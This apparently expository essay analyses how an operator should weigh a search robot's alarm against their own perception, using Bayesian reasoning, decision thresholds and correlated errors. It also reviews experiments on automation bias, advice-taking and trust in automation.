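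A base rate of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by 9 for the robot's alarm and by 1/4 for the operator seeing nothing gives odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance of a threat. Counting rooms gives the same result. Of 1,000 rooms, 100 contain a threat and 900 don't. The robot raises an alarm in 90 of the dangerous rooms and 90 of the safe ones. Among the rooms with alarms, the operator sees nothing in 18 dangerous rooms and 72 safe ones, so 18 of these 90 rooms, or 20 per cent, contain a threat.

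| Chance of a threat | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| After the robot's alarm alone | 50% | 90% |
| Robot reports a threat, operator sees none | 20% | 69% |
| Robot reports all clear, operator sees a threat | 5% | 31% |

The robot is the more accurate observer in both columns, but its alarm is probably false in the first and probably true in the second. So knowing which observer is more accurate isn't enough to decide whether to believe an alarm. When threats are rare, even a good sensor raises many of its alarms in safe rooms, because most rooms are safe. At a base rate of 1 per cent, 11 of every 12 alarms from this robot would be false.

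Designers often deliberately increase the number of false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in which they set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing critical events, and most alarms are then false. A run of false alarms may therefore mean that the sensor is working as intended.

### How likely must a threat be?

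If the chance of a threat is 20 per cent, the room is probably safe, but the team may still be right to stay out. Call the chance of a threat p, the loss from a miss M and the loss from a false alarm F. The expected loss is p × M from going in and (1 − p) × F from staying out. Staying out is better when p × M is larger, which happens when p is greater than F/(F + M).

Medical decision theory has the same rule for when a doctor should treat a patient who may be ill, though doctors haven't widely adopted it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with M and H with F gives the operator's threshold.

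| How much worse a miss is than a false alarm | Stay out if the chance of a threat is above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives a medical example of the second of these ratios. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20 per cent risk of prostate cancer, but not below, considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. If a miss could kill someone and a false alarm delays the team by half an hour, the ratio is far higher than four. The team should stay out of the room at a 20 per cent risk, even though the operator is right to think it is probably safe.

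If an injured colleague is inside, a miss might be only twice as bad as a false alarm, which raises the threshold for staying out to 33 per cent. The team should then go in if the probability of danger is 20 per cent and stay out if it is 69 per cent.

No sensor can measure how much each kind of error matters. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) treats the threshold as a preference, which reasonably differs between a young parent worried about cancer and an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures. A fire service would likewise have to decide how many wasted half-hours it would accept to prevent one injury.

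The formula also assumes that the decision-maker can't get any more information. Operators often can, by sending the robot back in or fetching a second sensor, but this is worth the delay only if the new reading could move the probability across the threshold. Likewise, the operator's own look is useful only if it could change the decision. If the base rate is 50 per cent and a missed threat and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. The chance of a threat is 69 per cent when only the robot reports one and 31 per cent when only the operator does, so the best choice in both cases is to follow the robot. An operator who always trusted their own eyes would be wrong in 20 per cent of rooms, while the robot would be wrong in 10 per cent.

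### What counts as seeing nothing

So far the operator has reported either a threat or nothing, but perception comes in degrees. A shadow by the filing cabinet might look slightly suspicious, and the operator has to decide how suspicious it must look before it counts as a threat.

Signal detection theory calls this cut-off the observer's criterion. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculate how an alarm should change it. In their example, the person and the alarm are equally sensitive, a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and the figures imply that threats are present half the time. A person working alone should report a threat even if what they see is up to twice as likely to occur in a safe room as in a dangerous one. If the alarm sounds, that limit rises to nearly four times. If it stays silent, they should report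 a threat only when what they see is at least 1.4 times as likely to occur in a dangerous room as in a safe one.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) also advises using a stricter criterion when the system hasn't raised an alert than when it has. An operator who sees the shadow should therefore take it more seriously when the robot has raised an alarm. This is compatible with thinking independently, as long as the operator doesn't then cite the shadow as separate proof that the robot was right.

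Meyer and Kuchar's method also measures how well calibrated a person's trust is. They divide how far the person shifts their criterion by how far the person should shift it. A ratio of 1 means the person gives the alarm the right weight, a higher ratio means they trust it too much, and a lower ratio means they trust it too little. People tend to give good alarms too little weight.

Even perfect weighting may improve accuracy very little. In the running case, with a base rate of 50 per cent and misses and false alarms treated as equally bad, the method gives the robot and operator together about 92 per cent hits and 8 per cent false alarms, compared with 90 and 10 for the robot alone. Meyer and Kuchar find that combining two observers helps most when they are about equally sensitive. When they aren't, a fairly small error in weighting can make the pair worse than the better observer alone.

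### When both make the same mistakes

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the errors are independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, but independent flags from both raise it to 83.1 per cent. If both had relied on the same X-ray, the second flag would add much less.

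Disagreement is affected too, though less obviously. With independent errors, our operator and robot would both miss 2 of every 100 threats and both raise a false alarm in 2 of every 100 safe rooms. Suppose that one or both of those figures is 6 instead, while each observer's own hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the chance of a threat becomes:

| Pattern of errors | Only the robot reports a threat | Both report a threat |
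|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 80% |
| They often miss the same threats | 16% | 81% |
| They often raise false alarms in the same rooms | 33% | 57% |
| Both of these | 28% | 58% |

When a robot reports a person and the operator sees nobody, the kinds of error they share can make the alarm more or less credible, so the operator needs to know which errors those are. Smoke, for example, could hide a person from both the robot's camera and the operator. Any person the robot did detect was then probably fairly visible, so the fact that the operator saw nobody counts more strongly against the alarm. A tailor's dummy, however, might make both of them think they see a person. If the operator sees nobody, there is probably no dummy to have fooled the robot, and the alarm becomes more credible.

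People show what Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect when they treat a machine's advice as independent of their own judgement, although both rely partly on the same evidence. In the researchers' mathematical model, the person then counts the shared evidence twice. The advice still helps if little evidence is shared. With more overlap, a weak system's advice makes the person's judgement worse than no advice would, and with a great deal of overlap even a strong system's advice does harm. The model deals with estimates of a quantity rather than yes-or-no alarms, so its exact boundaries don't apply to the search robot. But it suggests that a more accurate robot isn't necessarily more useful to the operator, because it may have become better at seeing what the operator can already see. Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to stay roughly constant as a system improves on the same kind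 of data, and to change when it gains a new sensor.

### When the machine senses something the person can't

An odourless gas looks the same as clean air. The operator reports seeing nothing in 80 per cent of rooms with gas and 80 per cent of rooms without it, so the likelihood ratio of "I see nothing" is 1. If 10 per cent of rooms contain gas and the robot specifically reports gas, the alarm alone implies a 50 per cent chance that gas is present. The operator's report doesn't change that chance, so a clear view of the room shouldn't reassure them.

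The alarm may not indicate what kind of threat the robot has detected. If half the threats in such buildings are gas and half are hidden people, and the robot detects both equally well, then the operator sees nothing in 50 per cent of dangerous rooms. The ratio is then 50/80, and the chance of a threat is 38 per cent. The original answer of 20 per cent applies only to threats that the operator can see 80 per cent of the time.

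The same reasoning can favour the operator. Silence from a robot with no smoke detector shouldn't reassure someone who smells burning plastic. In both cases, the operator should ask how likely this observer's report would be if that particular threat were present.

### What the disagreement says about the robot

An operator can also learn something about how reliable the robot is from a conflict, even before anyone finds out what is in the room. Suppose the robot is either good, and right 95 per cent of the time, or poor, and right 60 per cent of the time. The operator starts out 80 per cent sure that it is good.

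*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) gives the probability that two independent observers will agree on a question with two possible answers. If one is right with probability a and the other with probability b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), the chance that both are right or both are wrong. They disagree with probability a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b, the chance that exactly one is right.

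| | Operator is right 99% of the time | Operator is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A good robot disagrees | 5.9% | 41% |
| A poor robot disagrees | 40.2% | 48% |
| Belief that the robot is good, after one disagreement | 37% | 77% |

For the first column, we multiply 0.8 by 0.059 and 0.2 by 0.402, which gives 0.047 for a good robot and 0.080 for a poor one. The good robot's share of the total is 37 per cent. On an easy case like this, a good robot would hardly ever disagree, so one disagreement is strong evidence against it. On a difficult case, good and poor robots both disagree often, and the operator learns little. (Operators do in fact judge automation more harshly for failing at easy tasks, as Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) note in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*.)

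Whether to believe the machine depends on the operator's real accuracy, but operators can only go by the accuracy they believe they have. An operator might be right 60 per cent of the time in dim rooms but think they are right 99 per cent of the time. A good robot will disagree with them in about 41 per cent of cases. Because they overestimate their own accuracy, they expect a good robot to disagree 6 per cent of the time and a poor one 40 per cent, so they mistake the good robot for a poor one. If they began 80 per cent confident that the robot was good, four disagreements in ten cases would reduce their confidence to 3 per cent. An operator with the same eyesight who knew its limits would be 82 per cent confident after the same ten cases.

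Philosophers who study testimony have reached a similar view of surprising reports. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two of their models. In Bovens and Hartmann's, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one reports at random. A claim the listener finds improbable lowers their belief that the source is reliable, and one they expected raises it. Olsson and Angere's model also allows for sources that are wrong more often than chance, so a listener could come to treat a report as evidence for its opposite. An operator who distrusted the robot this much would treat its all-clear as evidence of danger.

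People seem to judge advisers in roughly this way when nobody tells them the right answers. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots, then heard a virtual adviser's opinion. Half never found out whether they had been right, but both groups valued the more accurate advisers. Later experiments made the advisers' errors depend on the participants' own, which distorted trust when participants received no feedback. Anyone who judges an adviser by agreement will overrate one who shares their mistakes.

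Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found the same habit with machines. Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The first 20 cases were chosen because most people felt confident about them, sometimes wrongly, and the model agreed with the majority on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of them. When participants received no feedback, this agreement affected how much they relied on the model in the next ten cases. In a second experiment, participants learned the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases, and their reliance then depended mostly on that figure. Searching a building is a very different task, but the result suggests that showing operators a robot's tested record could keep them from dismissing it out of misplaced confidence in what they see. Lu and Yin warn that people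 who don't know their own limits may rely too little on a model that complements them. This could easily happen with a gas sensor, which is most useful in rooms that look safe.

### Limits of the standard

The calculations need numbers that operators rarely have. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) points out that when people don't know how a system produces its recommendations, there is no single correct Bayesian answer without further assumptions about what they believe. Two sensible operators could assume different false-alarm rates and reach different conclusions from the same alarm.

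We can check how much uncertainty about the robot's false-alarm rate matters. If the rate were 5 per cent instead of 10, the chance of a threat in the original case would be 33 per cent instead of 20. If the rate were 20 per cent, the chance would be 11 per cent. A team that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should stay out whenever the chance of a threat exceeds about 5 per cent, which it does in all three cases. A team with a threshold of 15 per cent would need to know the false-alarm rate more precisely.

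A machine's test record can also mislead in unfamiliar conditions. He, Bharos and Gadiraju, in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, note that accuracy measured on one dataset becomes unreliable when the model is applied to data unlike that dataset. A robot tested by its makers in tidy offices may do much worse in a flooded basement, and the operator's eyes may do worse there too. Both likelihood ratios should then probably be closer to 1, giving the base rate more influence, but nobody can calculate how much closer without testing in flooded basements.

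Even in familiar conditions, average accuracy hides differences between cases. A strong sensor reading deserves more weight than a faint one, and a good look at a bright room deserves more than a glance into a dark one. *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) models the best policy as depending on the person's confidence, the machine's confidence and the machine's overall accuracy.

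Time is the most practical limit, because an operator at a doorway can't stop to estimate two hit rates, two false-alarm rates, a base rate and the relative harm of misses and false alarms. A fire service could make these estimates beforehand and turn them into simple rules, such as staying out after any gas alarm but taking a second look when the robot reports a person. The service would need to revise the rules whenever the sensor, the type of building or the harm from delay changed.

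## What do people do when a machine contradicts what they see?

In some experiments on conflicts like the one at the doorway, people gave the machine's evidence less weight than it deserved. In others, most people gave up their own answer because a robot disagreed with them, even though it was disagreeing at random. What participants could see for themselves ranged from 20 seconds of an open street to less than a second of a flashing image, which probably explains part of the difference.

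### A quiet street and a threat report

The study closest to our search robot scenario is a simulation that Matthews and colleagues cite from their group's earlier work. 118 students played soldiers checking a convoy's route through a town, each with an unseen robot partner. They stopped at 24 places and watched each one for about 20 seconds. The robot then sent a text message saying whether the area was safe or threatening, and why. Participants could replay the scene up to three times, without the message, before rating from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the robot's assessment and how likely they would be to act on its recommendation.

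The researchers made some scenes look more dangerous than others by adding broken windows, abandoned bags and people making angry gestures. When the robot's report matched how the scene looked, the ratings averaged about 4. When the two conflicted, they fell to about 2.5, just below the middle of the scale. So people trusted the robot a good deal less when it contradicted what they saw, but they didn't dismiss its report altogether.

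This roughly follows Bayes' rule, since a report that contradicts other good evidence is less likely to be true. But we can't say whether 2.5 was the right amount of trust. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the robot was or how common threats were, and nobody found out afterwards whether the robot had been right.

Only one of the eight quiet scenes came with a threat report. That scene showed office buildings and seven people standing near a bus stop. Half the participants read that an X-ray camera had picked up a weapon and several unknown objects. The other half read that the robot had detected agitated, disorganised speech, which they couldn't hear. Trust was fairly low in both groups but higher in the X-ray group.

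The researchers suggested that people may trust a robot more to detect things no human could perceive, or that something peculiar to this scene caused the difference. Treating the two reports differently is also reasonable, because a weapon in a bag can't be seen and a calm-looking street is hardly evidence against it, whereas an agitated person would probably have looked agitated. But one scene is not enough to show whether participants reasoned this way. The opposite conflict, in which the robot declared a very dangerous-looking place safe, also occurred only once.

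### How much each cue counts

A low rating shows that the conflict mattered, but not how much weight people gave to their eyes versus the robot. Matthews and colleagues measure those weights with the Brunswik lens model, which treats a judgement as a weighted sum of cues. In their example, a missing signature, poor grammar and a faked sender's address each make an email more likely to be fraudulent, though none of them proves that it is.

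Each cue has two weights in the model. Its ecological validity is how strongly it is associated with an actual threat, and its utilisation is how strongly it influences a person's judgements. Researchers estimate utilisation by showing someone many cases with different combinations of cues and fitting a statistical model to the answers, so the person doesn't have to know or explain how they decided. Two judges can use the same cues and still disagree because one gives more weight to bad grammar.

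The model measures a person's accuracy as the correlation between their judgements and the truth. In the simplest case, where all the useful information is in the weighted cues, this accuracy has three parts:

accuracy = predictability of the threat × consistency of the judge × match between the two sets of weights

Predictability is how closely the real threat follows the best weighted sum of the cues. Consistency is how closely the judge's answers follow the judge's own weighted sum. The match is the correlation between the two sums. If predictability is 0.9, consistency is 0.8 and the match is a perfect 1, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72. If the match falls to 0.8 because the judge gives some cues the wrong weight, accuracy drops to 0.58. An operator can therefore do badly either by giving a sensor the wrong weight or by applying the right weight inconsistently.

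In the group's experiment with this model, participants decided whether a human figure was a security threat. They saw some cues in the picture and received others in messages from a partner who had analysed sensor data. The partner was either a human called Morgan or an AI called SentinelAI. The researchers trained participants beforehand to tell strong cues from weak ones. They also set the true probability of a threat for every combination of cues, so they could compare the weights people used with the correct ones.

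People weighted cues from the picture and from their partner's messages fairly rationally, but they gave some cues, including aggression, less weight when the partner reported them than when the picture showed them. For example, if a sensor detected physical signs of aggression in someone who looked calm, participants would put too little weight on the sensor.

Giving a sensor too little weight can decide a conflict between its signal and what a person sees. Suppose that half of the people an operator observes are threats. A relaxed posture is four times as common among harmless people as among dangerous ones, and the sensor's aggression signal is four times as common among dangerous people. When both cues are present, they cancel out, leaving a 50 per cent chance of a threat. If the operator gives the sensor half its proper weight, its likelihood ratio is reduced to its square root, from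 4 to 2. The operator then puts the chance of a threat at 33 per cent and thinks there is good reason to believe their eyes, although the evidence is evenly balanced.

It isn't clear that people discounted these cues because a machine supplied them. The study included messages from a human partner to test this, and Matthews and colleagues describe participants as underweighting cues from both kinds of partner. Participants also saw one cue in a picture but read the other in a message, and a clenched fist may be more vivid than the words for it.

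Matthews and colleagues propose that a person and an AI can settle such disagreements by sharing how each weights the cues, and perhaps by averaging the weights. Averaging is a reasonable compromise when it is unclear which weights are right, but if the machine's are correct and the person's aren't, it removes only half the error.

### Judging first and hearing the machine second

In many experiments on advice, a participant answers a question alone, receives advice and then answers again. Researchers can then compare the two answers to measure how much the advice changed the person's answer.

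In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) used this design with more than 1,100 people recruited online. In the four main experiments, 436 people identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a forum post or the income bracket of someone described in census data. Each person judged 32 cases by placing a marker on a slider that ran from definitely one answer to definitely the other. They then saw where the adviser would put the marker and could move their own.

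The researchers told half the participants that the advice came from a person and the other half that it came from an AI. Both groups got the same advice, based on the average answer of about 50 people who had done the task earlier. Everyone learned that the adviser was 80 per cent accurate, and nobody found out during the task whether particular answers were right.

The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice:

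weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose the slider runs from 0, meaning a room is definitely safe, to 100, meaning it definitely contains a threat. An operator who starts at 20, hears a robot's estimate of 90 and moves to 41 has moved 21 of the 70 points towards that estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means complete adoption. The weight is negative if the operator moves away from the robot's estimate, and greater than 1 if they move past it.

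An average weight of 0.3 can mean that everyone moved 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, or that 30 per cent of people adopted it completely and the rest ignored it. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore split the response into two steps. In the first, activation, the person decides whether to use the advice at all, and in the second, integration, they decide how far to move. The researchers counted someone as activated if they moved the marker by at least 3.5 per cent of the slider's length.

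This happened in 34 to 54.5 per cent of responses, depending on the task. Calling the adviser an AI affected how often people changed their answers, but had little effect on how much they changed them when they did.

| Task | Which did most people expect to do better? | Accuracy before advice | Gain with "human" advice | Gain with "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | AI (66.7%) | 65.7% | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
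| City in a photograph | AI (62.0%) | 72.5% | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Sarcasm in a post | People (80.0%) | 73.1% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Income from census data | AI (66.0%) | 70.5% | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |

People used AI advice more often than human advice in the three tasks where most of them expected an AI to do better than the average person. They used human advice more often for sarcasm, where they expected people to do better. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that this prior belief largely explains the difference between the two labels. The belief is about ability in a particular task, as in the 1995 model. Our operator might similarly accept that a robot can detect gas but ignore its assessment of whether a stranger means harm.

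Participants seem to have used the advice selectively. With AI advice, accuracy in the painting task rose to about 77.5 per cent. The advice was 76.6 per cent accurate, so people did at least as well as if they had always copied it, even though they left their answers largely unchanged in many cases. To do this, they must have known, to some extent, when they needed help.

These figures don't measure how often people give way when advice conflicts with their own answer. They include cases where the advice agreed with the first answer, and someone who starts at 85 and fully adopts advice of 87 is counted as not having used it. The advice also came from other people, so it would rarely have been wrong in ways that seem bizarre to a human, whereas a real AI system might misread a photograph that people find obvious.

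Most of these questions are also about interpretation. A participant who thinks a street is in Chicago can accept that it is in New York without doubting that they saw the buildings correctly, but the operator at the doorway has to accept that the room contains something they can't see. Vodrahalli and colleagues report a similar pattern among dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion, even though expertise might be expected to make people more stubborn. These specialists were at least judging a familiar kind of image.

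### When people give up a correct answer

The strongest evidence of excessive deference comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone operation saw a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight greyscale images of possible targets for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

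A robot then gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as a partner that could process images but could make mistakes, and it had told participants that the final decisions were theirs. It agreed with them half the time and disagreed half the time, regardless of who was right. Participants chose again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
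| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Hardly anyone changed their answer when the robot agreed, so being asked the same question twice can't explain the reversals. People also took their second answer seriously. When the robot disagreed, their final decision on whether to fire went against their first identification in 61.9 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 66.7 per cent in the second.

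People were more willing to give up wrong answers than right ones. If we assume they were as accurate before disagreements as overall, the figures for the first experiment imply that they reversed about 72 per cent of wrong answers and 53 per cent of correct ones. They still had some sense of when they had been right, but it didn't protect them very well, because most of their first answers were correct and they had many more correct answers to lose.

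The second set of figures is not quite consistent. If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, about 45 per cent of answers would have been correct afterwards. Holbrook and colleagues found that people reversed right answers less often, so the figure should be higher than 45, but they report 41.3. Perhaps participants happened to be more accurate at first in the trials with disagreement, though they would have needed to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. The high rate of reversal doesn't depend on this figure.

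It may have been reasonable to follow the robot, because 12 trials without feedback gave participants little evidence that it was faulty. Holbrook and colleagues point out that participants might have inferred a fault, since the robot admitted it could be wrong and then disagreed with them half the time. However, someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should expect a robot with 90 per cent accuracy to agree with them in about 68 per cent of trials, and a robot that guesses to agree in 50 per cent. Six agreements in 12 trials are therefore only 2.2 times as likely with the guessing robot as with the accurate one. A participant who was 80 per cent sure at the start that the robot was accurate should still be 64 per cent sure at the end.

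The more serious mistake was assuming that the robot was good at the task. In the second experiment, participants rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although they had no record of its accuracy. If those ratings had been right, following the robot would have been sensible. The experiments therefore show that people will believe an untested robot has an ability it lacks and act on that belief, but not that they would follow a robot they knew to be unreliable.

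The conflict was also with a memory. The symbol that mattered was gone when the image came back, so people could not check it by looking again. An operator who doubts the robot's report about an office, however, can look again, turn on a light or walk around to the window.

### Not looking and not believing

Automation bias is following a machine's cue instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. In its weak form, an operator hears an alarm and pulls a team back from a room without looking inside. In its strong form, the operator looks and the room appears empty, but they follow the alarm anyway without good reason. The team stays outside in both cases, so a researcher who records only the decision can't tell the two forms apart.

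The drone experiments come closer to the strong form. Participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, so they knew of evidence against its answer, even if only a hazy recollection. Experiments in which people judge first largely rule out the weak form, because everyone examines the case before receiving advice. Operators outside the laboratory often hear the alarm first, so these experiments could underestimate how often people follow a machine without checking.

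Failing to look is harmful only if looking could have changed the decision. In the earlier example with a base rate of 10 per cent, half of the robot's 180 alarms in 1,000 rooms are false. An operator who withdraws at every alarm makes 90 mistakes, all of which only waste time. An operator who looks and then goes by what they see makes 36, but 18 of those send the team into danger.

The operator who looks therefore does better only if a missed threat is less than four times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is worse than that, a fire crew ordered to withdraw at every alarm isn't showing automation bias when it leaves without inspecting the room.

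The two forms also need different remedies. Having operators write down what they see before they read the robot's report would address the weak form. It would do little about the strong form, since participants in the drone experiments recorded their own answers first and most still reversed them. Those participants needed to know how accurate both they and the robot were.

### What tips people towards resistance or deference?

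People's confidence in their first judgement has the clearest effect on whether they defer to the machine. In the first drone experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. The averages in the second experiment were 67 and 50. Vodrahalli and colleagues also found that people's use of advice depended on their own confidence, the confidence of the advice, and whether it agreed with their answer. Age, education and other personal characteristics had no consistent effect across their tasks.

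Relying on confidence makes sense if people tend to be more confident when they are right. It helps less when they can't perceive the threat, as with an odourless gas.

The difficulty of the task probably affects confidence. People in the convoy simulation had 20 seconds and several replays, and their trust dropped when the robot contradicted the scene. People in the drone task had a fraction of a second, and most deferred to the machine. This fits the idea that people defer when they can't see well, but the comparison is only suggestive because the studies differ in many other ways, including that the convoy simulation measured ratings and the drone task measured decisions. Within the drone studies, the online group was less accurate at first and reversed its decisions more often, but it also consisted of different people.

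The order of presentation could matter for a similar reason. Someone who has already formed a view can compare it with the machine's report, whereas someone who has just read "threat" may search the room for a threat and interpret a shadow as one. All of these experiments let people look first, so they can't show how large this effect is.

There is just as little evidence on workload. An operator who is steering the robot, answering the radio and watching the time has less attention for the doorway, which ought to make them more likely to comply without checking. But workload could also cause an operator to miss the alarm or ignore it. Matthews and colleagues note that operators of traditional automation commonly deal with conflict by neglecting the system and relying on their own judgement. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that demanding situations make people more inclined to see a robot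 as humanlike and so to trust it. But their experiments didn't vary workload, and participants could deliberate for as long as they liked.

In both drone experiments, high stakes seem to have made people favour the safer action rather than think for themselves. Participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies. Wrongly killing civilians was the worse mistake, so participants needed more persuasion to fire than to hold back. By the same logic, a search team that fears missing a threat would readily defer to an alarm in a room that looks safe but resist an all-clear in one that looks dangerous.

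It is also hard to make stakes feel real in a simulation. Average anxiety in the convoy study did rise, from 1.59 out of 5 in the calmest scenes to 2.63 in the most threatening. But participants who felt more anxious overall trusted the robot neither more nor less than the others.

General attitudes to machines had more influence in that study. People trusted the robot less if they disliked the idea of interacting with robots, or if they thought that automation either works perfectly or is useless. Both correlations were modest, at a little under 0.3, so neither attitude would reliably predict how any one operator would behave.

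### Ratings and choices

People's opinion of a machine doesn't always affect whether they follow its advice. In the first drone experiment, some participants worked with a life-sized robot in the room and others with an animated version on a screen. Those who worked with the physical robot rated it as slightly more intelligent (4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for the animated version), but they were no more likely to change their answers.

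The second experiment had nearly the opposite result. Participants' ratings of the three virtual robots' intelligence didn't differ significantly, but participants reversed their answers slightly more often for a talkative humanoid (67.9 per cent) and a talking machine with no human features (68.9 per cent) than for a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box (65.1 per cent). The ratings alone would not have revealed this effect, which is small compared with how often participants gave way to any of the robots.

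People who considered the robot more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people changed their minds because they thought the robot was competent, not only because they wanted to conform. But the researchers collected the ratings after the task, when people who had just abandoned several answers on the robot's advice had an incentive to think well of it.

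Participants in the convoy simulation rated their confidence in the robot's analysis at 3.51 on average and their willingness to act on its recommendation at 3.44. The two ratings were almost perfectly correlated across participants, so they seem to reflect a single opinion rather than separate measures of trust and behavior. No participant had to send the convoy down the street or turn it back, so the drop to 2.5 during a conflict can't be converted into a proportion of people who would have overruled the robot.

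People can also lose confidence in an answer without changing it. In the first drone experiment, people who stuck to their answer after the robot disagreed lost about 9 points of confidence, which counts as using the advice under the two-step account. People who switched to the robot's answer were no surer of it than they had been of their own, with average confidence of 48.9 before the robot disagreed and 48.4 afterwards.

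## How does disagreement change beliefs about the machine's ability?

People who gave in to the robot in the drone experiments had decided that their own answer was probably wrong. An operator can also decide that the machine performs poorly. That belief outlasts the disagreement, so an operator who decides at one doorway that the sensor is unreliable will give its report less weight at the next.

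Operators often learn the truth about a room late or not at all, so they judge the machine by what they can check. The search robot's operator can't smell an odourless gas, but can see whether the robot is right about an open door or a person by the window. Operators use their own perception as the test because it is immediate, takes no extra effort and doesn't feel fallible. Someone who looks into a room that appears empty assumes it is empty, so a robot that reports a threat there seems wrong.

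Operators notice a machine's mistakes mainly when they are sure of the answer themselves, so they judge its ability mostly from the cases where they need it least. In a dark or smoky room, they can't tell its errors from its successes. After a month of searches with a robot, an operator may know a lot about how well it does on things people find easy and almost nothing about how well it does on the rest.

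### Harmless failures

Muir and Moray ran two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated industrial process and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automation. The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even if it did not affect the whole system's performance. The experiments tested process control rather than perception, but they show what operators infer from a visible fault.

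A harmless error is still evidence about the machine's ability, even if trusting the machine less because of it may seem unfair. If a robot reports a coat stand as a person in a building that everyone has already left, nobody is harmed, but the operator learns that the sensor can confuse the two. The same mistake in a later search might delay the team by half an hour. Trust should fall by the right amount, but a significant drop doesn't show that it did.

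When operators distrusted one function of a component, they also came to distrust another function of the same component, but not an independent component or other systems. By the same logic, a robot that misreads a radiator should lose some credibility on other heat readings but none on gas readings. However, operators can only make this distinction if they know which part of the robot produced the report. If the robot combines readings from a camera, a heat sensor and a gas detector into the single word "threat", operators can't tell which part was wrong, and one bad component could discredit the others.

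Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and took over from automation they distrusted. They also monitored automation less the more they trusted it. These habits can preserve mistaken beliefs, because operators will miss faults in a trusted machine they have stopped checking and won't see a distrusted machine perform well once they have switched it off. This may partly explain why operators' trust changed very little with experience, apart from a few notable exceptions.

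### Trust against self-confidence

A lower opinion of the machine doesn't always lead an operator to overrule it, because the alternative may be worse. Lee and Moray proposed in 1992 that operators choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in their own ability. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016) summarises later work as showing that people will often forgo the automation when their self-confidence is greater than their trust.

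The proposal came out of an experiment by Lee and Moray, which *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. In Lee and Moray's statistical model, trust after a trial depended on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred, so a single fault could keep lowering trust after the pump was working again.

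Suppose the search robot's operator rates the sensor at 7 out of 10. They would follow it in a dim basement, where they rate their own eyesight at 5, and overrule it in a bright office, where they rate their eyesight at 9. A disagreement can change either rating. In the office, the operator might lower the sensor's rating to 4 or start to doubt their own eyesight, and only doubting their eyesight would make them more likely to follow the sensor.

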